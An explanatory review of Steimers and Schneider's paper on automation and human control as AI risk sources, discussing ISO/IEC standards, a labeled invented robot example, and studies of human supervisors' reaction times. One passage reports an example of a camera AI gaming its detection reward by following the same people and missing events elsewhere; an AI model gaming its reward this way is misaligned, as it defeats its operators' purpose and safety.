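# Degree of automation and control as a source of AI risk (Steimers and Schneider)

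## What the paper says about automation and human control

The degree of automation and control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which it works independently of human supervision and control. The degree of automation is low for a camera that only warns a forklift driver and high for a forklift that drives itself through a warehouse with nobody watching. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) lists this property as one of eight that can make an AI system dangerous and that engineers should examine before the system goes into use. André Steimers and Moritz Schneider wrote the paper in Sankt Augustin at the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (IFA) of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the statutory scheme that insures workers against accidents on the job.

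According to DGUV's web page *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, which lists the paper, IFA does research, advises on the development of AI-based assistance systems and helps write standards. So Steimers and Schneider write for people who must decide whether a particular machine is safe enough to put next to a worker. They have in mind protective devices and assistance systems such as Altendorf's Hand Guard, which watches for hands near a saw blade, and Blaxtair, a camera that detects people near industrial vehicles. They argue that existing standards for safety software give little help with such products. A tester can check ordinary software by trying the extreme values of each input, but a system that interprets camera images has far too many possible inputs for that.

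### Risk and its three factors

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Steimers and Schneider take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, and set aside a broader one in which risk can also include good outcomes. A source of risk is a property of a system, or of the way people use it, that can lead to harm. A system can have a source of risk and still pose little risk. For example, a highly automated machine may pose little risk if nobody ever goes near it.

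To assess the risk from these sources, Steimers and Schneider propose a process that combines two standards, ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices. The manufacturer decides what level of risk is acceptable, identifies and analyses the hazards, compares the risk with the acceptable level, reduces any risk that exceeds it, and monitors the product once it is on the market. The last step comes from medical devices, which interact with the human body, a system too complex for anyone to test every case beforehand.

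Within this process, the analysis treats severity and probability separately. At a workplace the probability of harm depends on three factors:

- how exposed people are to the hazard;
- how often a hazardous event occurs;
- whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

Steimers and Schneider do not state which of these the degree of automation affects, but most of what they write about it concerns the possibility of avoiding harm.

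### The eight sources and where they came from

The list has two blocks:

- **Ethical aspects:** fairness; privacy; degree of automation and control.
- **Reliability and robustness:** complexity of the intended task and usage environment; degree of transparency and explainability; security; system hardware; technological maturity.

To identify these eight sources of risk, Steimers and Schneider started with the research literature on machine learning and noted the problems that researchers kept returning to, such as models that nobody can explain, discriminatory decisions and deliberate attacks. At this stage they also considered automation, asking how far people should automate a task as well as how far they can. They cite Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

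They then compared their candidate risk sources with a survey of quality-assurance measures by Houben and colleagues, a comparison of certification requirements by Mock and colleagues, and current work in the international standards committee for AI. Finally, they applied the list to recent fatal accidents to check whether a risk assessment built on it would have had to address the technical faults that investigators later found. They report that it would have, except that some accidents were traced to hardware weaknesses, so they added system hardware to the list.

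This is a sensible way to compile a checklist, but the accident check is weaker than it may sound. Steimers and Schneider knew the causes of the accidents before they applied the list, several of the sources are broad enough to cover many failures, and they do not say which accident matched which source. The procedure also does not measure how much each source contributes to risk. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, expect that new accidents may expose new weaknesses, and ask others to investigate each source in depth.

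The list's predecessor was a short conference chapter by Steimers and Bömer (2021), *Sources of Risk and Design Principles of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the growing number of accidents with AI called for changes to the classical design principles of safe systems, and that manufacturers should assess AI-specific sources of risk early. Steimers and Schneider write that the chapter identified some of the risks but left out security, lacked a structured process for a complete risk assessment, and described the sources too briefly to convey the difficulties. Their 2022 paper adds security, a structured process, and fuller descriptions of the sources.

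### An ethical matter or a safety matter?

The two blocks come from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Steimers and Schneider leave out legal questions and divide their sources of risk between the other two headings. Their decision to put automation under ethics fits poorly with their own text. They describe the second block as the one that directly influences safety, yet they also write that highly automated systems can pose risks to reliability and safety. At the end of the paper they defend their placement of fairness, conceding that fairness measures can also make a system more robust, but they don't defend their placement of automation.

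Placing automation and control outside the second block could mislead a safety engineer assessing a machine that can crush a hand. An engineer who worked through only that block would check the hardware and the training data, but not whether the operator can stop the machine.

Cataloguers of AI risk have also had trouble with the paper. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of more than 1,700 risks taken from 74 existing frameworks, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The paper by Steimers and Schneider is the fourteenth of these frameworks, and a short summary, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025), reproduces its two blocks without comment. In *The AI Risk Repository*, the database's makers, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), classify each risk by cause and area of harm. In a version of their coding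 that covers 65 documents, they attribute the paper's risks to the AI system, an interaction or an unclear cause. They attribute none to a human decision or to intent, and place none specifically before deployment.

Slattery and colleagues also put none of the paper's risks under human–computer interaction, which is surprising because that domain has a subdomain for AI systems that diminish human control. They spread the risks over six other subdomains, and by elimination the entry on automation is probably under AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. That would be an odd place for it. Steimers and Schneider hold that no present AI system is autonomous in the strict sense, because people set its task and its training. The hazard they describe can arise without conflicting goals, whenever a machine does something unexpected and its operator cannot see it or stop it.

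### How automation produces risk

According to Steimers and Schneider, the degree of automation determines how much the operator can learn about the system's behaviour and how they can still intervene. An assessor therefore has to ask how much automation the application needs, and whether the system supports the operator and leaves them room to act.

Steimers and Schneider then say that highly automated systems may behave unexpectedly, in ways that are difficult to detect and control, and so can threaten reliability and safety. They make this argument in two sentences and cite no study for it. Automation alone does not make behaviour unexpected, since an automatic door works without supervision and is quite predictable. Unexpected behaviour comes largely from another source of risk on their list, the complexity of the task and the environment, which exposes a system to situations that nobody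 considered during design. Automation leaves less chance to stop an error before it causes harm. If a system only recommends a movement, a person can reject a wrong recommendation before the arm moves. Once the system also carries out the movement, someone has to catch the error while it is happening.

Human control depends partly on the responsiveness of the system, which Steimers and Schneider name without developing. For example, a stop button is of little use if the machine takes three seconds to respond. Control also depends on what they call a critic, meaning a technical function or a person that validates or approves the system's automated decisions. A technical critic might be a second safety instrument on a critical control. Engineers call this redundancy in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly. A human critic either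 intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges the system's decisions. Steimers and Schneider mention these two roles together, but a system that needs acknowledgement waits for the person to answer, whereas a person who must intervene has to notice the problem while the machine keeps running.

Steimers and Schneider argue that a human critic does not automatically reduce the risk and may add to it, because people take time to react and may misunderstand the situation. This seems to be the most useful point in their account. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), another taxonomy, gives much the same warning under the name "control risk". It calls for fast manual overrides and for supervisors with enough training to take over, and points out that a supervised system can be harder to control than it looks. Developers of a fully autonomous system may assume that the system always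 bears full responsibility, which can make emergency measures simpler to program, while developers of a supervised system have to allow for a person who may or may not act. Steimers and Schneider give no figures for reaction time or misunderstanding, so their account leaves open how often a human critic helps or makes matters worse.

Systems that continue to learn in use can acquire new functions and adapt to changed conditions, but they can also drift away from their original specification and are hard to validate. Steimers and Schneider discuss this as a problem for the system. It is presumably also a problem for the critic, because an operator who has spent months learning how a machine behaves may be relying on outdated knowledge.

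Steimers and Schneider see a tension between the autonomy of people and the automation of machines. They write that, as a rule, a high degree of automation restricts what people can control and influence. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes that more automation must mean less control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) sets out his alternative, which measures automation and human control on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both. The scheme also includes two opposite failures, too much automation with too little control and too much control with too little automation. Steimers and Schneider's rule is true of many systems, but automation does not have to restrict control, and they assume as much when they ask designers of automated systems to provide the control options that users need.

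The advice in the paper is to divide roles between people and the AI system deliberately during development, with input from future users and experts in the field of application. Human action should always take precedence, the degree of automation should suit the context, and the controls should be understandable and behave in operation as they did in design. It is less clear how much of this an assessor could check, because Steimers and Schneider grade automation on a seven-level scale but do not say which level suits which task or what would count as enough control. They also leave two questions open: who is responsible when an injury may stem from either an operator's wrong input or faulty sensor data, and under what conditions an AI system can take control without causing injury.

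### An illustration: a robot and a stop button

This example and its figures are invented. A collaborative robot, which shares its workspace with people, picks up metal parts at a bench. A worker is within reach of the arm for half the operating time. Once every 1,000 hours, the vision system mistakes another object for a part and the arm swings the wrong way. If the worker is within reach, the arm hits their hand two seconds later and breaks a finger.

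In the first case, the worker faces the robot. They take one second to notice the wrong movement and press the stop button, and the arm takes another half second to stop. The worker prevents nine out of ten collisions. In the second case, the employer has given the worker another machine to load because the robot runs by itself. The worker takes three seconds to look up, understand what is happening and reach the button, which is always too late to prevent the collision.

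| | Worker can stop the arm in time | Worker cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | half of operating time | half of operating time |
| Hazardous event | once per 1,000 hours | once per 1,000 hours |
| Harm avoided | 9 times in 10 | never |
| Expected injuries | one per 20,000 hours | one per 2,000 hours |

The risk is the product of the factors: 0.5 × 1/1,000 × 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 × 1/1,000 × 1 in the second. The robot is equally error-prone and the injury equally severe in both cases, but the second risk is ten times higher because the worker has lost the chance to avoid the harm. The second worker still has a stop button and, on paper, still supervises the robot, but neither changes the result.

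Automation can also affect the other factors. A system that drifts as it learns may cause hazardous events more often. But a robot that needs no attendant may let the worker leave the area, which lowers exposure and could make the more automated arrangement safer. An assessor has to consider all three factors before concluding that more automation means more risk.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a formal version of the idea. It splits automation into three scores between 0 and 1: one for who decides, one for how hard it is for a person to override the system, and one for how slowly anyone detects a failure. The overall degree of automation is the highest of the three:

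A = max(A_decision, A_override, A_detection)

Two of the three scores concern the chance to catch an error, which fits the reading given here. Using the maximum as the overall score is less convincing for the robot. The arm selects its own movements in both cases, so A_decision and the overall score are both 1, whether or not the worker can stop it. The paper mentions an average as an alternative, which would distinguish the two cases. If the override and detection scores are both 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, the averages are 0.4 and 1.

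The remedies that Steimers and Schneider suggest also affect different factors. One is to program an arm to grip only specified workpieces, since a system can recognise a workpiece more easily than it can recognise a human in every posture and kind of clothing. This makes the hazardous event rarer. Another is for a system to request verification from a person when it is uncertain, though they note that a collaborative robot would first have to move its arm into a safe state. The pause gives the second worker the three seconds they need, but the robot will not request verification if it mistakes a glove for a part with full confidence. A technical critic, such as a separate sensor that halts the arm whenever a hand comes too close, would cover that case without relying on the worker's attention.

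## The scale of automation and its treatment in standards

Steimers and Schneider grade automation in seven degrees, using a scale from ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard for AI that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Their paper came out in March 2022 and the standard in July, so they worked from a draft. Under the published standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a system counts as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. According to a note in the standard, designers give AI systems varying levels of automation.

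### Seven degrees and three places for the human

For each degree, Steimers and Schneider record whether the human is in, on or out of the control loop. A person in the loop takes part in the system's operation. A person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person out of the loop does neither. Steimers showed the table again in a DGUV presentation on 19 October 2022, with the same degrees but different entries for the human.

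| Counted from 0 | Degree | What the system does | Human, paper (March 2022) | Human, slides (October 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator fully controls it | in the loop | in the loop |
| 1 | Assistance | It assists an operator | in the loop | in the loop |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions run automatically while an external agent keeps control | in the loop | in the loop |
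| 3 | Conditional automation | It sustains a specific performance while an external agent stands ready to take over | in the loop | on the loop |
| 4 | High automation | It performs parts of its mission without external intervention | in the loop | on the loop |
| 5 | Full automation | It performs its entire mission without external intervention | in or out of the loop | on or out of the loop |
| 6 | Autonomy | It can change its domain of operation or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight | out of the loop | out of the loop |

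The numbers in the first column are not in the original. Steimers and Schneider mistakenly write that the seven levels run from 0 to 7, which would make eight, and they call full automation level 6. They seem to have counted from 0 at the bottom of the scale and from 1 at the top.

The slip could cause confusion because engineers already use a numbered scale for road vehicles. SAE J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, whose names correspond to the first six rows of the table. It has no seventh level for autonomy, presumably because cars aren't meant to choose their own destinations. Full automation is level 5 for a car but level 6 in the paper, where level 5 would have to mean high automation. Assessors can avoid the problem by recording the name of the degree instead of its number.

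Deciding which row a machine belongs in is harder, because the difference between a "sub-function" that runs automatically and a "part of the mission" that needs no intervention is far from obvious. The robot in the earlier illustration performs its whole mission without help, so it belongs under full automation whether its worker is watching it or loading another machine. The degree of automation therefore does not reflect the tenfold difference in risk between those two arrangements.

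The columns for the human might have captured that difference. Steimers and Schneider write that the table shows human control decreasing as automation rises, but the March version hardly shows this, because the human is in the loop in every row below autonomy. In the October version, control declines in stages, from in the loop to on the loop and finally to out of the loop. Steimers gives no reason for the change in the slides. The October version fits the descriptions better, though, because someone who stands ready to take over when necessary is on the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

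The label matters because a machine will carry on when its operator is inattentive unless it needs their approval to act. A manufacturer who relied on the March table could describe the operator of a highly automated press as "in the loop" and, when assessing the possibility of avoiding harm, credit them with control that they exercise only if they are watching.

The double entry for full automation points to a limit of the whole scale. The degree of automation describes what a machine can do by itself, but an employer can run the same machine with or without an attendant. A risk assessment therefore needs both the degree and the loop, which describes how the employer has arranged the work around the machine.

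### The argument that no machine is autonomous

Steimers and Schneider hold that no existing system belongs in the top row of the table and that full automation is the most anyone can build at present. They call a system autonomous if it runs on its own rules and is not subject to external control or oversight. They call any other system heteronomous, meaning that external rules govern it or an external agent can control it.

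Nobody writes the rules of a trained machine learning model by hand, but people define the learning algorithm, determine the training data and specify the task, so the system does not create its rules entirely by itself. Steimers and Schneider call the belief that it does a common misconception. They conclude that people have "complete supervision" of the process and extensive means of controlling it.

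Steimers and Schneider then turn to Kant, for whom autonomy is the capacity to act in accordance with objective morality and not under the influence of desires. They take this to link autonomy to free will, which they argue AI systems lack because all of them are deterministic. They also use a distinction from *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A machine has operational morality if its designers entirely determine the moral significance of its actions, and functional morality if it can make moral judgements when choosing an action, without direct human instructions. A full moral agent can monitor and regulate its own behaviour in view of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect, and can form its own ethical principles. Steimers and Schneider say that today's systems have only operational morality and lack emotional memory, intuition and self-awareness.

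Most of this discussion concerns free will and moral judgement, which have little to do with safety at work. A forklift without free will can still drive through a warehouse with nobody able to stop it. The ISO/IEC definition of autonomy requires only that a system can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. In the introduction to the standard, ISO/IEC also states that words such as "learning" and "decisions" are not intended to anthropomorphise AI systems. Kant, Wallach and Allen may help to show that machines are not moral agents, but engineers do not assume that they are when they design a guard for a robot.

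The reply about machine learning is more to the point, and I think "complete supervision" is where it goes wrong.

 

People control the training by choosing the algorithm, the data and the task, but this does not tell them what rules the training will produce. Later in the paper, Steimers and Schneider write that deep neural networks are usually almost impossible for a human to explain. They also give an example of a system that can depart from what its makers wanted. A camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to collect very high rewards by following the same people with its sensors, so it may miss critical events elsewhere. People chose the algorithm and the task here too, but those choices did not prevent the behaviour.

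Appealing to determinism does not fix the argument. Steimers and Schneider exempt systems that continue to learn in operation, so even on their account not all AI systems are deterministic. More importantly, a deterministic system can be uncontrollable. A boulder rolling downhill follows the laws of mechanics, but nobody can stop it. A random system can also be controllable, since someone can unplug a machine that draws lottery numbers at random.

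A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. Neither condition mentions determinism. The specification also warns that developers cannot determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so the model can always have states that nobody has identified.

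The narrower claim that human choices shape the rules of every present system still holds. It is relevant to who is responsible for an accident, but it does not assure an operator that the system can be controlled. Under the paper's definition, external rules are enough to make a system heteronomous, even if no external agent can control it. In TS 8200, too, heteronomous systems range from those under direct control to those under no external control.

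### Whose goals?

The Bavarian research institute bidt, which studies digital transformation, criticizes the ISO/IEC definition in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*. It objects that the definition would require a system to choose its goal as well as how to reach it. It is then unclear how the system's "own" goal relates to the reasons people had for building it.

The entry also points out that in other definitions, the goal is given to the system. An expert forum of acatech, the German academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous if it can achieve a predetermined goal independently and adapt to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the autonomy of unmanned systems in terms of goals assigned by a human operator or another system.

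Under either of these definitions, a forklift that finds its own way to an assigned shelf could be autonomous, but under the ISO/IEC definition it is at most fully automated. European machinery law adds another meaning by defining autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work in its area of travel and operation without permanent interaction by an operator. bidt also finds this definition odd, because a machine whose safety function failed would stop being "autonomous" when it should only stop being "safe". A manufacturer could therefore sell a machine as autonomous under the law while an assessor using the paper's scale correctly said it was not.

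The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines an AI system as one that generates outputs for a given set of human-defined objectives. If people must define the objectives, a system that replaced those objectives with its own would fit the definition poorly, so the claim that no AI system is autonomous is nearly true by definition.

This difficulty arises in practice with AI agents. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve "its goals". Suppose a user gives an agent a broad task and the agent sets its own intermediate goals. The agent arguably belongs in the top row of the table if those intermediate goals count, but it belongs under full automation with the forklift if only the user's original goal counts. The definition of autonomy does not specify which goals count.

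The first amendment to the standard, which ISO/IEC put to the vote as a draft between August and November 2025, does not settle the question either, because it deals with generative AI. It adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", and a short passage on aligning AI with human values. It does not change the definitions of autonomy and AI agent or the clause on autonomy, heteronomy and automation. The catalogue entry for the European version gives March 2027 as the publication date. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025, but its title does not indicate a subject, so there is no reason yet to expect it to deal with agents.

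### Automation as a risk factor in other standards

ISO/IEC 23894, the general standard on managing AI risk, also lists the level of automation as a risk source in its Annex B. The standard is of limited help on human intervention because it uses "control" in a different sense. ISO/IEC explains in TS 8200 that control in the risk-management standard means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. A company can have excellent control in that sense even if nobody is able to step in and stop an AI system.

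The closest match to the paper is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Clause 8 discusses properties of AI systems and the related risk factors, beginning with the "level of automation and control". It then covers transparency and explainability, the complexity of the environment, resilience to malicious inputs, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. These are six of the paper's eight sources of risk, some under slightly different names. The report omits the other two, fairness and privacy, as one would expect in a report on functional safety.

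The match should not count as independent confirmation of the list. SC 42, the AI standards committee under ISO/IEC JTC 1, approved the technical report project in April 2020 and assigned it to its Working Group 3 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Steimers and Schneider write that they compared their sources with that group's current work, and their references include a 2020 document with the report's title. The two lists may share a history, but neither text establishes what either took from the other.

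The technical report supports the objection to classifying automation under ethics, because the committee listed automation among the risk factors for functional safety, along with hardware faults and malicious inputs.

TR 5469 also offers a different way of classifying AI, according to what depends on it for safety. The main usage levels are these:

- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions there.
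- **A2:** the AI is part of such a system but cannot make automated decisions, for example because it only performs diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while building the system, with the same division between functions that can and cannot decide automatically.
- **C:** the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
- **D:** the AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

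ISO/IEC includes the level of automation and control among the factors it considers highly relevant to this classification. A second axis is how far the AI technology can satisfy the properties a safety-related system needs.

The usage levels distinguish cases that the seven degrees treat as the same. Suppose the robot at the bench has a conventional sensor that stops the arm whenever a hand comes too close. The vision system that selects the parts would probably fall under level C, because its mistakes determine how often the sensor has to act. If the employer removed the sensor and relied on the vision system to recognise hands, the AI would move to level A1. The robot would be fully automated in both cases, but in the second an error in the AI could directly remove the worker's protection.

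TR 5469, a technical report, describes methods without prescribing a particular solution. It also records that mature functional-safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid its use. In April 2023 SC 42 agreed to ballot a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which would set requirements for functional safety and AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that at the same meeting the committee also agreed to ballot guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Dividing the work this way is understandable, but a safety assessor will need both documents whenever a human supervisor is one of the protective measures.

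### Control points and the transfer of control

Steimers and Schneider complained in 2022 that international standards covered only some aspects of AI, such as controllability, and did not apply to safety-related systems. The published version of TS 8200 partly addresses this complaint with a clause on the design of safety-critical systems. It also includes concepts that the paper lacks.

A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The specification distinguishes this handover from the use of the controls. After receiving control of a robot arm, for example, a worker may still need additional time to decide what to do with it.

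Every use of control has a cost, which ISO/IEC defines to include time, space, energy, materials and effects on the surroundings. Transferring control also has costs. Ideally, a transfer should stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupt the system and the person as little as possible. Designers should also allow for uncertainty on both sides of the handover. If a robot arm would hit a worker's hand in two seconds, the transfer would have to be fast enough for the worker to act and the arm to stop within that time.

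TS 8200 also partly specifies what Steimers and Schneider call responsiveness. It recommends that each state of a system last long enough for someone to carry out tests and operations on it, and that qualified people be able to observe it. It also distinguishes safety from correct operation. For instance, an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed to operate as specified without becoming unsafe. A robot arm can also be unsafe while moving exactly as programmed, if somebody's hand is in the way. A supervisor who waits for a fault message before intervening will miss that danger.

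The specification treats controllability as important at every level of automation and a technical prerequisite for human oversight. This position fits Shneiderman's separate axes for automation and human control better than it fits the paper's single scale.

Controllability does not guarantee that a person will intervene in time, however. TS 8200 defines an out-of-control state as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down. The robot whose worker has turned away is not in such a state. It meets both conditions for controllability as long as someone who looks can see its movements, but the worker still responds too slowly to prevent the injury. An assessor can test the button and the brakes on the machine alone, but has to study people at work to find out the worker's response time.

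## Experiments and workplace studies of people supervising automation

Steimers and Schneider warn that a human critic does not guarantee a lower risk and may even raise it. Psychologists and engineers have studied slow reactions and misunderstanding for decades, mostly in laboratories and driving simulators, where they can make the automation fail at a chosen moment and record what the person does next. Such experiments can isolate a cause, but they are short and simplified, and participants probably expect something to happen. They also tend to compare different ways of dividing the work between person and machine. Testing whether the person raises the risk also requires a comparison with the machine working alone, which researchers have made mainly in studies of AI advice.

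### When the automation breaks down

In 2014, human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, by how much the machine did and by how well people performed. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

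While the automation worked, more automation went with better performance (average tau of 0.51 across 16 studies). After a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand, performance was worse where there had been more automation (average of −0.34 across nine studies). More automation also went with a lower workload (−0.24) and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29), which is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. The result on awareness supports what Steimers and Schneider say about misunderstanding, though only five of the eleven studies that measured awareness found a loss, and two found a gain.

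The gain in routine performance matters as much for a risk assessment as the loss after a breakdown, because automation that weakens the supervisor can still lower the risk if it fails rarely enough. Suppose that a better vision system made the robot in the earlier illustration swing the wrong way once every 20,000 hours instead of once every 1,000. The distracted worker, who never stops the arm in time, would be injured once every 40,000 hours, compared with once every 20,000 for the attentive worker beside the old robot.

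The group found the steepest losses where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments in the comparison measured this.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that any of this applies to complex workplaces. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Only two of the other four tested professionals on something close to their own job, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full simulator, more automation made no difference to routine performance, and situation awareness improved. The paper also cites a US aviation report on airlines that defined fixed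 levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in different combinations.

This is a serious objection, but the main question, whether professionals recover well from a failure, is still largely untested. Of the five studies that Jamieson and Skraaning compare, only the one with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that the pooled results may help designers of simple work environments, and a saw with a hand detector is arguably closer to those than to a nuclear control room.

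### How long people take to respond

The best data on reaction time come from studies of automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control after a warning or a critical event. Take-over time ran from the warning or event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 mean times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

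Part of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. In one study, drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average. In another, drivers who had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Across all the studies, drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Take-over time therefore depends on a driver's motivation as well as their ability, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two. For this reason, an assessor shouldn't treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed property of drivers.

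Drivers also responded more slowly at higher levels of automation. They averaged 2.14 seconds under partial automation, which requires them to keep watching the road, and 2.80 seconds at the higher levels, which let them do something else until the car alerts them. The higher levels were still associated with slower responses after Zhang and colleagues accounted for urgency, the type of warning and what the driver was doing.

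Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that averages can mislead a safety engineer, because collisions happen to the unusually slow drivers and a mean hides them. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12 percent above the median, so a mean of 2.25 seconds implies a median of about two seconds. The robot arm in the earlier illustration hit the worker's hand after two seconds, so roughly half of these drivers would have responded too late, even without counting the half second the arm needs to stop. The comparison is loose because a driver has to move hands and feet back to the controls, while a worker may already have a hand near the button.

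A quick response may also be poor. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites the 2019 meta-analysis for the finding that people with more time take over more slowly but perform better. But Martens and Zhang state that the meta-analysis covered only takeover time, not quality. The support for better performance seems to come from an earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite.

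### People who approve an AI system's output

Some critics only have to accept or change the system's answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on such arrangements, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It is the most direct test of the strong claim because every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

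Vaccaro and colleagues express the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions, measured in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

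Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the difference. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

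So the strong claim holds for some tasks, and the danger is greatest when the critic is worse at the task than the machine. The AI systems in these experiments are now more than three years old. If newer systems outperform their supervisors at more tasks, human approval will more often add errors. But accuracy counts all errors equally, whereas risk also depends on their severity. A critic who wrongly rejects many harmless outputs but catches the one that would injure somebody may reduce risk while lowering accuracy. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

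Recent work narrows the finding without overturning it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical participant had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, and never learned which answers were correct. When participants received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the correct answer, human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the interval includes zero), but they did worse when participants received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). None of the original experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this result. Berger and colleagues are still right that laboratories have mostly tested beginners. Workplace operators may not be much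 better prepared, since a machine that rarely fails gives them little chance to learn what its failures look like.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, published in January 2026, describes three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. They saw an AI prediction before deciding, except in a baseline condition. The researchers varied the format of the task and of the prediction because people with AI help had not been more accurate than the AI in any of the previous studies they discuss.

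### Workers who take instructions from technology

Steimers and Schneider also write that a high degree of automation generally restricts what people can control. Surveys are better suited than laboratory tasks of an hour or two to checking whether this is true of a job. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 6,153 people from DiWaBe, a 2019 telephone survey of more than 8,000 employees at about 2,000 German companies. These people had reported how often technology gives them instructions, for example about the next step in their work. The average answer was between "rarely" and "sometimes".

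The table gives standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.10 means that workers who scored one standard deviation higher on instructions scored, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the outcome.

| Outcome | Instructions from information technology | Instructions from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to organise one's work | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Influence on working speed | −0.10 | −0.09 |
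| Repetition of working steps | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Information overload | not significant | 0.13 |
| Physical exhaustion | not significant | 0.10 |
| Feeling drained | not significant | 0.07 |

Workers who took more instructions from technology reported less control over their work on every measure in the survey. This agrees with Steimers and Schneider, but the associations are small and their cause is uncertain, since employers may find it easiest to computerise jobs that were already repetitive. The answers are workers' own perceptions, only 16 percent of those contacted took part, and much of the technology was not AI.

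The survey also covered jobs in which the technology decides and the person carries out the decision, the reverse of supervising a robot. Niehaus and colleagues consider this arrangement common, although the theories of good automation they review recommend the opposite. The seven degrees of automation barely reflect it. A warehouse system that tells a picker where to walk and what to lift would probably count as assistance, near the bottom of the scale, even if the picker has no say in the work.

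Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources published from 2010 to 2025 on the hazards of AI for workers. Threats to workers' agency, autonomy and voice appear in 93 of them, 33 of which are primary research. These counts measure how much people have written about a hazard, not how large it is. Schulte drew up the 14 hazard categories before the review began, and the team neither added nor dropped any.

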